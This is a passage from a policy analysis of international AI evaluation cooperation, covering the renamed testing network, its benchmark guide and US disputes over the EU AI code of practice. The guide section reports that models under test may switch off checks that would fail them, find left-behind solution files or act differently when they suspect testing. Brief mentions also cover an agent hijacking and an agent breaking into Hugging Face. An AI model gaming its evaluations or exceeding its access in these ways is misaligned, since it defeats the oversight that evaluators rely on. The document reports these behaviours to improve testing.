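The security reason is plausible. Someone could use a model that is good at finding software flaws to attack a government's systems, and a few weeks' head start gives defenders time to make repairs. The request was also for a delay, not a permanent ban. But a senior official also gave Politico a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies".

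The restriction seems to have lasted only weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, described the reversal as a softer stance on international safety work, though neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had responded to requests for comment.

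The episode shows that access can be fragile when it depends on one government's goodwill. Britain has more to bargain with than the other network members. It has the closest testing partnership with the United States of any member and its own arrangements with the companies, but it still lost early access because of a White House request that was not based on any public rules.

### Is it better to work with one country at a time?

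For the United States, the main advantage of working with single countries is control over secrets. Each additional government that handles unreleased models or unfixed flaws makes a leak more likely. Companies may also refuse to hand over a model if ten governments will see it. With Britain, which the 2025 memorandum describes as among America's "most trusted security and defense partners", officials can discuss results that they could not share at a network meeting.

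Separate deals also suit the administration's other aims. The United States is the stronger party in talks with Japan or South Korea and can link testing to exports and technology controls, whereas in the network it is one of ten members and needs the others to agree. Work outside the network can also be quicker. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent led to a repair within a day, while the network's exercises took months and led to advice about methods.

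These are good reasons to test unreleased models with very few partners, but weaker reasons to stay out of the network's exercises, which have used models anyone can download and mostly public tasks. Britain helped lead all three network exercises while also testing American companies' unreleased products.

Separate agreements are also a poor way to get institutes to agree on methods, which is the network's purpose. Ten members would need 45 agreements to cover every pair, and each pair might choose a different method. The o1 report shows that even the two closest partners had not agreed on a method.

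Smaller members lose the most when the United States makes agreements with single countries. The three Technology Prosperity Deals cover three of the network's nine other members, all of them rich countries with established institutes. Kenya has no such deal, but it supplied fraud tasks and Kiswahili translations that American testers could not easily have produced. The United States loses too, because American companies sell their models in countries whose languages US AISI found it could not test properly without native speakers.

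Members without early access can still test open models. UK AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap keeps narrowing, early access to American models will be a weaker bargaining tool, though a few months still matter a great deal when a new model can break into company networks.

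Other countries are also making agreements without the United States. In June 2026 the standards agencies of South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Canada signed a pact to gain a larger say in international AI rules amid US-China rivalry, according to The Korea Times' *5 nations sign AI alliance pact to shape global tech rules* (2026). All five countries belong to the network, and two had signed Technology Prosperity Deals less than a year earlier.

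The European Union is the most awkward omission from the three deals for the United States. The EU AI Office is a regulator and will judge American models whether or not CAISI works with it. If American officials want the office to use methods they consider sound, they need to work with its testers while those methods are still being settled. They can do that through the network but not through any of the deals.

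## The network's new name and its published guidance

Since their last joint test, the network's members have worked mainly on written guidance. Between December 2025 and July 2026 they agreed on a new name that drops the word "safety", a list of principles for testing AI models, and a 20-page guide to running one common kind of test. American experts supplied much of the material for the guide. The members also dropped some of the subjects they had taken up in San Francisco.

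### The announcement of December 2025

The new name became public on 8 December 2025. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported it in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* after seeing a draft document that mentioned a "re-focus" of the group's priorities. UK AISI confirmed the change the same day, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025), and a British press release followed on 9 December.

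In the release, the UK government attributed the new name to the network's "evolving priorities", saying that the science of measuring AI had to keep pace with the technology. It added that public trust is "vital to AI adoption" and that the network's work would help to build it. Adam Beaumont, UK AISI's interim director, promised to help partners develop "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI". The word "safety" appears in the release only as part of the old name, and "risk" and "harm" do not appear. Raimondo had made the same argument about trust and adoption in San Francisco, but she had also warned against releasing uncertified systems, a warning the release did not include.

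NIST's own account, two months later, did not mention a change of name. It said the network was "founded" by CAISI, which was still US AISI in November 2024, while British officials had not named a founder. NIST officially regards US AISI and CAISI as one body. According to notes on its older pages, Lutnick "re-established" US AISI as CAISI in June 2025. Even so, "founded" is a stretch, because the leaders who signed the Seoul statement had already announced the plan for the network.

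The two governments also explained the network's work differently on 13 February 2026, the day it published its principles. UK AISI wrote of building trust and supporting "confident adoption", while NIST presented American membership as a way to promote American values and counter authoritarian influence. Both were introducing the same technical list, which covers how to run tests and so can suit governments that have different reasons for running them.

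### Why "safety" went

There is reason to suspect that the United States was behind the removal of "safety" from the network's name. Its own institute, CAISI, had lost the word six months earlier and hosted the meeting at which the members confirmed the new name. NIST's AI Safety Consortium also dropped the word in May 2026, when it became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST said that the change would help it carry out Trump's Action Plan, as The National (2026) reported. This is direct evidence of what the administration wanted for a body it controlled, but it dates from six months after the network changed its name.

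Some members of Congress disliked the word "safety" and wanted a different name for the American institute before Trump returned to office. In 2024 a committee approved a bipartisan bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to set up a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, according to Axios (2025). In May 2025 the Trump administration was still considering a name for the institute that kept "safety", Axios reported. There is no public record of American delegates asking the network to drop the word.

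Britain dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name before the United States did. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the British government announced at the Munich Security Conference that its AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that AI was a technology to "supercharge, not suppress", and that the institute would concentrate on "the most serious risks" to national security. The change drew criticism at home and abroad. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, noted that the institute's tests had covered subjects from chemical weapons to manipulation and effects on society, and described a "sharp turn" in British policy.

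Kyle's reasons were about the British institute, but they suggest that Britain would probably have been comfortable with a network name that lacked "safety". Britain had more influence than most members because it helped to lead much of the network's work. But Kyle did not propose a new name for the network, and the members did not adopt his preferred word, "security".

The old title had also become inaccurate, because the two oldest members of the network of "AI Safety Institutes" no longer called themselves that. The EU AI Office never had, and the French member's title contains *sécurité*, which can mean either safety or security. But at least five members (Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea) still had safety institutes in 2026.

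The explanation for the new name with the most direct support is that the members wanted a narrower technical remit. In their July 2026 guide, they wrote that the network had "re-focused its work on strengthening the science that underpins AI evaluations". Their earlier work fits this explanation. Before the San Francisco meeting, the European Commission described testing as one of three tracks of work, with the eventual aim of "complementary testing", in which members' tests would add to one another. The network's three joint exercises were all about method. The new name described this work better than the old one.

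The stated reason for the change may be incomplete. The published texts would look the same whether the members removed "safety" because the United States objected or because all ten found the word out of date. Comparing texts can show when a change happened and how far it went, but it would take earlier drafts or an account from someone in the room to show who wanted it. According to the British release, the San Diego meeting "confirmed" the transition, which is a small clue that the members had settled much of it beforehand.

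The most likely explanation combines these causes. Once Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes, the old title was awkward, and members who liked it had little to gain from defending it against the country hosting them. The members then chose neutral words. The new name includes neither Britain's "security" nor CAISI's "standards" and "innovation", which is some evidence that no single government dictated it, though the same name could have resulted if the United States had objected only to "safety".

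### Eight points of consensus

The network's first publication under its new name was a short list of principles drawn from the San Diego discussions. UK AISI summarised eight areas of agreement. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before they build or run it;
- explain their methods and choices so that others can repeat the test;
- match their effort to the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use;
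- check for mistakes, for instance by reading transcripts, even when money is short;
- describe each test separately, including how they elicited the model's abilities;
- make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists;
- state how uncertain the results are and design tests whose results hold outside the laboratory;
- consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently across them.

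Few competent testers would object to any of the eight points, several of which come from the joint exercises. If the pilot's three teams had followed them, for instance, they would have agreed on the purpose of their reading test first. The points do not name any dangers that evaluators should test for or cover what a government should do about a bad result.

### The argument over risk models

The members and the AI companies they consulted also recorded five questions they had not agreed on. Four were practical: what to prioritise when resources are short, what information to share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems instead of only the models inside them. The fifth, whether evaluations should use "risk models", was the closest to the network's original purpose.

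A risk model is a theory of how the thing a test measures could lead to harm in the real world. Suppose an AI model answers 80% of a set of hard virology questions correctly. An evaluator with a risk model would ask who might misuse the AI model, which step in making a pathogen that person could not manage alone, and whether the questions test that step. If the person lacks laboratory skill and the questions test textbook knowledge, the score is weak evidence of danger.

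As UK AISI summarised the argument, risk models are useful because they tie tests to concrete scenarios instead of abstract abilities. The argument against requiring them is that many evaluations do not measure risk. For example, a company comparing two models on public benchmarks may only want to know which is better at its work.

The European Union has a legal reason to want risk models because its AI Office must enforce the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) presents research, partly by the office, on how to learn about risks from evaluations without imposing too much work. The office has also hired the consultancy Technopolis Group to develop risk models and matching evaluations to help enforce the Act.

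The American position is less obvious. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and a risk model is one way to demonstrate that a risk is real. CAISI would therefore have reason to accept risk models for hacking or biological weapons, but less reason to accept the EU office's project, which covers the much wider category of "sociotechnical" risks, including effects on society. The published summary does not show which members argued for what.

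### NIST AI 800-2

Two weeks before the network published its principles, CAISI released a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks. The draft is voluntary guidance for technical staff at organisations that build, use or test AI. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI drew on its experience of testing models with leading American companies. The draft has a glossary and three sections, which cover defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, implementing and running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results.

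US AISI had concentrated on a different kind of guidance. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), published as NIST AI 800-1, gives developers "risk-based" advice on managing the danger that people will deliberately misuse their models to cause harm. The second draft was open for comment when Trump took office. The newer guidance focuses on the quality of measurement and applies equally to testing a model's arithmetic and its knowledge of explosives.

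In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights organisations praised NIST's effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible, and asked the agency to strengthen and expand it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged NIST to take account of Princeton researchers' findings on the reliability of AI agents. Comments closed on 31 March 2026.

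The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) appeared in July and clearly draws on the American draft, NIST AI 800-2. It cites the draft ten times in its main text, and its two working sections have almost the same headings as the draft's first two. It has no counterpart to the draft's third section, on analysing and reporting results. The members put the interpretation of results outside the guide's scope.

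American influence was limited in other ways too. The members used the British testers' term "capability elicitation" for what NIST calls "performance optimisation", and much of their advice on it follows a UK AISI protocol. They recommended British and Singaporean testing software, Inspect and Moonshot, and referred readers to a Singaporean handbook for more detail. Their advice on reading transcripts relied on a paper that UK AISI and CAISI wrote together in 2026, while their governments' technology deal was still in dispute. The guide is also based on a NIST text that was still a draft, so the two could diverge if NIST revises it.

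### Deciding what to measure

The guide is meant for third-party evaluators, who did not build the model and usually do not plan to use it. It covers existing automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. UK AISI described the contents in four parts, beginning with the purpose of the test.

Evaluators should first write down why they are testing. They should then define the "measurement construct", the particular ability they want to measure, such as answering graduate-level science questions. Finally, they should check that the test measures that ability. For example, a low score on a science test written in difficult English might reflect poor reading.

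Next comes the choice of benchmark. The members advised evaluators to survey the public ones, read some of the questions, and ask:

- whether the benchmark measures the ability directly or only something related to it, in which case evaluators should draw on experts and "threat models" to justify the connection;
- whether it is too easy or too hard to separate the models, as happens when all the best ones score near the top;
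- whether it has enough varied questions to support a conclusion;
- whether the models may have seen the questions in training, which would inflate their scores.

The members also warned that evaluators who want software to do the marking may end up testing abilities that software can mark easily instead of those they care about. Evaluators should therefore decide deliberately whether to automate, and compare the software's marks with human ones on a sample. The judge models in the network's own agent test had been unreliable, which showed the need for these precautions.

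### Making results comparable

For the second part, the members separated how a model produces its answers from how evaluators mark them. Evaluators should always use the same criteria and graders for every model, but the conditions for producing answers may vary with the purpose. They should hold the instructions constant to find out whether one set works better on one model than another, but adapt them to each model to find out the most it can do, because a poor prompt reveals little about what a model could do with a good one.

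This gives the pilot's three teams a rule they had lacked but does not tell them which approach to take. Two institutes can both follow the guide and still publish different scores if one measures ordinary use and the other measures the upper limit. If both document their choices, readers can at least see why the scores differ.

The members added two other principles from the American draft. Test conditions should resemble real use as far as practical, and evaluators should weigh thoroughness against cost. The members did not settle whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice, a question that matters to smaller institutes.

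### Getting the best out of a model

The guide covers elicitation in the most detail. Evaluators try different instructions and settings, see which work, and record each change. They risk adjusting the test until the model does well on those particular questions, partly by luck, and then reporting the result as its general ability.

To prevent this, the members recommended dividing the questions into three sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. Evaluators should not look at the last set while tuning. With a benchmark of 200 questions, they might use 4 for first experiments, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final score.

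The split makes the score more trustworthy but less precise. Canada's institute illustrated the loss of precision in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry ministry, ISED. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, which indicates how much the score might change with a different set of similar questions. The same calculation for a model with 87 correct answers gives about 79% to 92%, so the four-point lead may be due to chance. A model that answers 38 of 46 questions correctly also scores about 83%, but its interval is wider, at roughly 69% to 91%. The members acknowledged that their percentages were a rule of thumb and that the number of questions in each set matters more.

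Evaluators also choose how to combine repeated attempts at the same question. Suppose a model solves a task one time in five, and evaluators let it try five times.

| Scoring rule | Expected score on such tasks |
|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 20% |
| Solved if a majority of attempts succeed | About 6% |
| Solved if at least one attempt succeeds | About 67% |

All three scores are correct. The average suits someone who will use the model once, while success in at least one attempt suits someone worried about an attacker who will keep trying. The guide recommends that evaluators choose the rule that fits their purpose and report which one they used.

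Evaluators should also record how much reasoning they allowed the model, which company's servers ran it, and whether its safeguards were on. Some providers run a model at reduced numerical precision to save money, which can weaken it. Safeguards can cause a model to refuse a task, and software may count the refusal as a wrong answer, making the model look less capable than it is.

### Running the test and finding mistakes

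The last part recommends that evaluators number each version of their code, try a small run before a large one, and keep complete records of what the model received and produced. It also recommends against relying on an average score alone, because many faults show up only when someone reads the transcripts.

Some of these faults come from the models. A model may look up the answers online, switch off the checks that would fail it, or find a solution file the testers left behind. It may also behave differently when something in the question suggests that it is being tested. Evaluators should report any sign of this, but the members cautioned that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and nobody yet has a reliable way to measure that.

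The members also advised checking for a badly configured model by comparing its results on the exploratory questions with scores published by the developer or others. This will catch only severe faults, since two to five questions are too few to distinguish a correctly configured model from one that has lost a tenth of its ability.

### The essays that came with the guide

Individual members wrote essays on the open questions. UK AISI's announcement listed three, by the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France. Canada's institute listed a fourth, by the EU AI Office's Safety Unit, and referred readers to it for the opportunities and risks a test should address.

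The essays discuss danger more than the joint guide does. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) tells evaluators to begin by identifying the risks of the particular product. A chatbot that invents a historical fact is a nuisance, but a customer-service chatbot that invents a refund policy costs someone money. The paper also recommends naming failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall, and retesting until they stop. The joint guide does not attempt to give such a rule for deciding whether a product is ready.

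Canada's institute argued for openness by default, with exceptions for material such as weapons-related questions and methods of getting past safeguards. It suggested that evaluators share such material privately with developers or members of the network. It also described transparent evaluation as a prerequisite for "accountable AI governance". That phrase would have been hard to reconcile with Kratsios's speech in New Delhi if it had appeared in a text that all ten members had agreed to. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to start from the decision their work will inform and ask which results would change it.

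CAISI wrote none of the four essays, but the Canadian authors cited its draft guidance and linked to its template for evaluation reports. American influence on the network's texts thus came mainly from documents that CAISI had written for its own purposes. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, confirms that Australia's institute contributed to the joint guide, but it is unknown which country wrote which part.

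### What survived from San Francisco

| Subject in November 2024 | Principles of February 2026 | Guide of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common testing methods | The whole list | The whole guide |
| Interpreting test results | Findings that non-specialists can follow | Out of scope |
| Risk assessment | An open question about risk models | One possible reason to run a test |
| Inclusion | Tests should consider languages and cultures | No advice on languages; some allowance for small budgets |
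| Synthetic content | Absent | Absent |

Synthetic content disappeared most completely. Australia and Canada had published the network's research agenda on it in July 2025, so the members had not abandoned the subject when Trump took office. Inclusion faded more gradually. The members had learned through months of translation that tests in English alone are inadequate, but the guide reflects this only in a remark that people use AI across languages.

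Its scope explains part of this. The members excluded tests of safeguards, agents and how models tend to behave, as well as studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. They said they might cover these areas later and that automated tests are likely to be the first ones new evaluators run. Starting with automated tests was reasonable, but the members left out most of the tests that bear directly on whether a model is dangerous.

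### Is shared measurement enough?

A critic could call this work hollow. An institute could follow the guide perfectly, find that a model answers 95% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, and still not know whether the model would refuse to help a poisoner, whether it would help a poisoner more than a search engine would, or whether the result is bad enough to delay a release. The guide does not address these questions. A government could cite a well-run test as proof that it takes AI seriously without ever saying what result would worry it.

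Ten governments can agree on methods even when their aims differ. The EU needs evidence to enforce a law against systemic risks, while CAISI works on national security and, under an agreement listed by NIST, helps the US government evaluate AI before buying it. Both can benefit from counting errors the same way without sharing a list of harms. A common list would also have been of little use without common methods. Even if two institutes had agreed that a model scoring above 90% was too dangerous to release, their teams in the pilot could have reached opposite verdicts because of a fault in one team's software.

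This is a good argument for beginning with methods, but a weaker one for leaving out harm. In November 2024, the same ten members agreed on a joint statement about risk assessment, though each remained free to weigh risks in its own way. Agreement about risk was therefore possible, at least while the United States wanted it.

After the Seoul meeting, UK AISI announced that the members would next work on guidance for testing agents, whose mistakes are actions such as sending money to the wrong person. Evaluators must decide which actions are unacceptable before they can grade an agent's work, so the members will find it harder to set harm aside. CAISI has relevant experience because it hijacked ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and it could shape this guidance as much as it shaped the first.

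## US objections to the European code of practice

The EU AI Office helped run the network's cybersecurity tests in 2025. It also supervises the EU code of practice, a voluntary document for developers of general-purpose AI models. In April 2025, a few weeks before Lutnick told CAISI to guard against foreign regulation, the US government urged the European Union not to adopt the code in its draft form. The European Commission published the final version that July, and most of the leading American developers signed it.

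American officials have complained about many European laws besides the code, and most of their threats since then have concerned digital taxes, competition law and the rules for online platforms.

### Who wrote the code and what it covers

Independent experts wrote the code with input from companies and other interested groups, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Office organised the work, which took nearly a year, and the Commission published the code on 10 July 2025.

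The US government thought the code was too hard on large companies, while campaigners thought these companies had too much influence on it. Euronews (2025) covered a report by the campaigners, which complained that civil society groups, publishers and small companies had little access to the drafting process and in workshops could mostly just vote on questions with emojis. The privacy professionals' association IAPP reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said AI stakeholders had "co-designed" the code and that it was "aligned with their needs".

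The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every developer of a general-purpose model. The transparency chapter includes a form for documenting the model, and the copyright chapter explains how to draw up a policy that complies with EU copyright law. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose a "systemic risk" under the Act. These risks include cyberattack, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

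### Testing a model for hacking ability

Suppose an American company is training a model large enough for the code's safety chapter to apply, and expects it to be good at hacking. The company must notify the Commission that it is developing the model and write a framework that states in advance how much risk it will accept. The framework might, for example, require strong safeguards if the model can break into five or more of ten practice networks.

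The company first works out how the ability could cause harm, including who might misuse the model and what those people could not do without it. It then tests the model and tries hard to draw out its best performance, because a real attacker would do the same. Its own staff get the model into three of the ten networks. The code also expects developers to bring in outside testers, with some exceptions, and these testers get it into six. The company cannot rely on its own lower figure, and it should leave a margin for whatever both teams missed.

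Next, the company adds safeguards. It might train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen what users ask, and offer the full version only to security firms it has vetted. It must also protect the model from theft. Then it tests whether the safeguards work. If the risk is still too high, it should not release the model. Otherwise, it sends the AI Office a report with its results and reasoning. After the release, it monitors the model for problems and reports serious incidents.

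The company makes most of the judgements in this process, since it chooses the limit and the tests and writes the report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 The Future Society and other campaign groups complained to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The groups wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations itself.

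### What a signature does

The AI Act still binds developers that do not sign the code, as Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than developers that prove compliance by other means.

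The AI Office could still find fault with a company that had signed the code. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law firm's blog, notes that following the code brings no legal presumption of conformity, whereas following a harmonised standard would.

### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code. At least eight are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and Writer. Mistral AI of France and Aleph Alpha of Germany signed too. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's main developers, are not on the list.

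Meta is the most prominent company to refuse to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, called a draft "unworkable and infeasible" in February 2025. That month, an executive at Google's parent company, Alphabet, also complained that the draft went too far on copyright and third-party testing, but Google signed. In May 2025, two weeks after news of the American protest broke, an EU official told Euronews (2025) that US companies were "very proactive" and did not seem to be pulling back because of the change in administration.

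American companies signed the code despite their government's objections. The Act applied to them anyway, and the code was the surest way to know what the Commission expected, so their signatures do not show that they liked it.

The code is easy to confuse with a newer one on labelling AI-generated content, which helps companies meet separate transparency rules. More than 180 organisations have signed the newer code, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

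### Enforcement and the delays

The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also have a model withdrawn from the European market.

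The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with developers as officials' "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Later in the autumn, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents, such as one in July, when an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result.

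The office has few people for this work. In July it had 145 staff, 34 of them working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission has proposed adding 38 posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

Meanwhile, a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus delayed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems until December 2027, or until August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas, such as hiring. The delay did not apply to the part of the Act on which the code is based, which covers companies that build general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*,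 written before the package was final, noted that it would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over these companies.

### The letter of April 2025

The clearest American objection to the code is a letter from the US mission to the EU. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reported on 25 April that the mission had written to the Commission and several European governments to argue against adopting the latest draft as it stood. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the letter had arrived.

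The mission did not publish the letter, so accounts of its contents come from journalists and their sources. Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli, in *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, quoted a person who said that the mission had called the code excessively burdensome and raised concerns about both the code and the AI Act. The government had also offered its technology experts to explain these concerns to EU officials. In a later version of the story, Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), the same person said that the mission had asked the EU to pause the whole Act unless it addressed the American objections.

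There is little doubt that the United States opposed the draft, since two news organisations reported the letter and the Commission confirmed receiving it. The request to suspend the whole Act is less certain because it rests on one anonymous source. Accounts also differ on how much the Americans wanted. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* said they insisted that the EU withdraw the code, and Bloomberg's story began by saying that the administration was pressing Europe to "ditch" it. But Bloomberg, like Bertuzzi and Whitford, reported that the letter itself argued against adopting the code in its current form. The US government also offered its experts for further talks, so it may still have hoped for a better draft.

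The letter came from diplomats, and no report connects CAISI with it. The experts on offer could have been CAISI's or someone else's.

### Objections to the AI Act

American officials have objected to the AI Act more openly than to the code. In 2025 the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) added the Act to its annual list of foreign measures that it considers barriers to American exports. *Trump’s USTR Puts America First* (2025), published by NetChoice, which represents technology companies, welcomed the addition.

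The report that USTR (2026) released on 31 March still listed the AI Act. Writing for Public Citizen, a consumer group, St. Louis (2026) objected to the listing in *Trump’s Updated “Special Book”* and accused the administration of serving big technology companies. NetChoice and Public Citizen disagree about nearly everything in these reports, so their agreement that the Act is listed can be trusted. Neither group's account mentions the code.

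Being on the list has no direct legal effect. American negotiators learn from the list what to raise, and the other government learns what may come up.

### Pressure over other digital laws

Trump and his administration attacked European technology rules from the start, in remarks that were not about the code. In January 2025 Trump told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the rules were "a form of taxation", and Vance criticised the EU's platform and privacy rules in Paris the next month. In April, when the Commission fined Apple and Meta a total of €700 million under competition rules, a White House spokesman called the fines "economic extortion".

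The United States and the EU reached a trade deal in July 2025 that set a 15% tariff on most European goods. The joint statement on its details was delayed because the United States wanted concessions on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Sun Malaysia. In the statement, published on 21 August, the two sides promised only to "address unjustified digital trade barriers" and did not name that law or the Digital Markets Act. PYMNTS's *EU Tech Regs Survive, For Now, in Trade Agreement With US* (2025) called this a win for the EU, at least for now.

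The vague wording also left the dispute unresolved. In December 2025, USTR threatened to charge European service companies fees or restrict their business in the United States. According to China Daily, it complained that it had raised its concerns for years "without meaningful engagement". Mistral AI was among the companies it named, according to Transport Topics. Mistral had signed the code, but the complaint concerned lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives aimed at American service companies in general. In May 2026, USTR welcomed progress on the trade deal and said that Brussels still had to deal with non-tariff barriers, according to Reuters' *USTR welcomes EU progress on trade deal* (2026).

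The threats escalated that summer. In June, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on any country that taxes the digital services of American companies (Stan 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). In July, members of Congress asked him to investigate the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act under Section 301, a trade law that lets the United States retaliate against unfair foreign practices (Stanciuc 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Then the Commission announced a fine of €890 million on Google under the Digital Markets Act. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said there would be a trade investigation (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*).

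| Date | American action | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Trade-barriers report | AI Act, Digital Markets Act and other laws |
| April 2025 | Letter from the US mission | The code, and reportedly the whole AI Act |
| August 2025 | Joint trade statement with the EU | "Unjustified digital trade barriers", with no digital law named |
| December 2025 | Threat of fees or limits on European service companies | Lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives |
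| March 2026 | Trade-barriers report | AI Act and many other laws |
| June 2026 | Threat of 100% tariffs | Digital services taxes |
| July 2026 | Trump's announcement of a trade investigation | Fines on American technology companies |

The letter is the only one of these actions known to target the code. The Action Plan came out two weeks after the code's final text, but its complaint about "codes of conduct" concerned international bodies and did not name the EU. American officials who object to "unjustified digital trade barriers" may have the code in mind, but the fines and taxes cost American companies far more, and the Commission had not yet fined anyone under the code's parent law when the administration made these threats.

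### Is the code too burdensome?

The US mission reportedly called the code burdensome, but press accounts contain no American estimate of what it would cost. The Commission replied to such complaints that the code is voluntary and that signing it saves work. Signing does save work compared with proving compliance some other way, but this does not address the objection that the duties themselves are too heavy. That was apparently the American view, since the mission also objected to the Act.

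At a conference in the autumn of 2026, Virkkunen acknowledged that Washington opposes international regulation because it fears harm to innovation, but argued that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

The burden on the largest developers may also be smaller than it looks, because they do much of this work already. In 2024, US AISI and UK AISI tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release, and in 2026 Trump set up a voluntary process for the US government to see the most capable models early. The costs are harder to justify for a smaller company, but few smaller companies build models that the safety chapter covers.

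### Does it go beyond the Act?

The mission's detailed complaints are not public, so the best statement of this objection comes from business. Heiber and Torres (2024), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argued in December that the first draft went beyond the AI Act, placed a disproportionate burden on American companies and endangered their intellectual property. They wrote while Biden was still president and spoke for companies, not the government. The Trump administration probably heard the same complaints, though. Kaplan said in February 2025 that Meta would "make sure that they understand what we experience".

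The Commission responds that the code creates no new obligations. But the Act's few lines on the subject require developers to evaluate their models with up-to-date methods and reduce systemic risks, and any working instructions have to add detail. For example, the Act does not plainly require every developer to have outsiders test its models, but the code calls for this from most signatories to the safety chapter. The Commission can defend such testing as one good way to evaluate a model, while a company can object that legislators never voted for this duty.

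The Commission has the better legal argument, because a company can decline to sign the code and meet the Act's requirements differently. But the code may still become the standard for every company in practice. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, wrote that the AI Office's first requests show it expects companies to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If the office does judge companies that refused to sign by the code's contents, the critics will have a stronger case than they had in 2025.

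### Does it single out American companies?

The rules apply to models on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Whether the strictest ones apply depends on how advanced a model is, so Mistral has the same duties as OpenAI if its models are equally powerful.

The code still affects American companies more than others, because they build most of the most advanced models. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, makes a similar argument about the Digital Markets Act. ITIF counted five American companies among the seven the EU had designated as "gatekeepers" under that law. It accepts neutral, evidence-based and proportionate regulation as legitimate, but objects when a law overwhelmingly affects American firms.

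That reasoning is weaker against the code. A safety rule for the most powerful models will fall mostly on companies in whichever country builds them, just as rules for large aircraft fall mostly on the few companies that make them. To prove discrimination, American officials would need to show that the EU chose the threshold to spare European companies, or that it enforces the rules more leniently for European or Chinese ones. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed the code, so it is worth watching whether the AI Office questions Chinese developers as closely as it has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic.

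### Does it expose secrets?

Companies worry that documents about how they build, test and protect their models could leak to competitors or hackers. The AI Act requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential, and most of what a developer sends to the AI Office under the code does not have to be published. The main exception is the summary of training material that the Act requires developers to publish.

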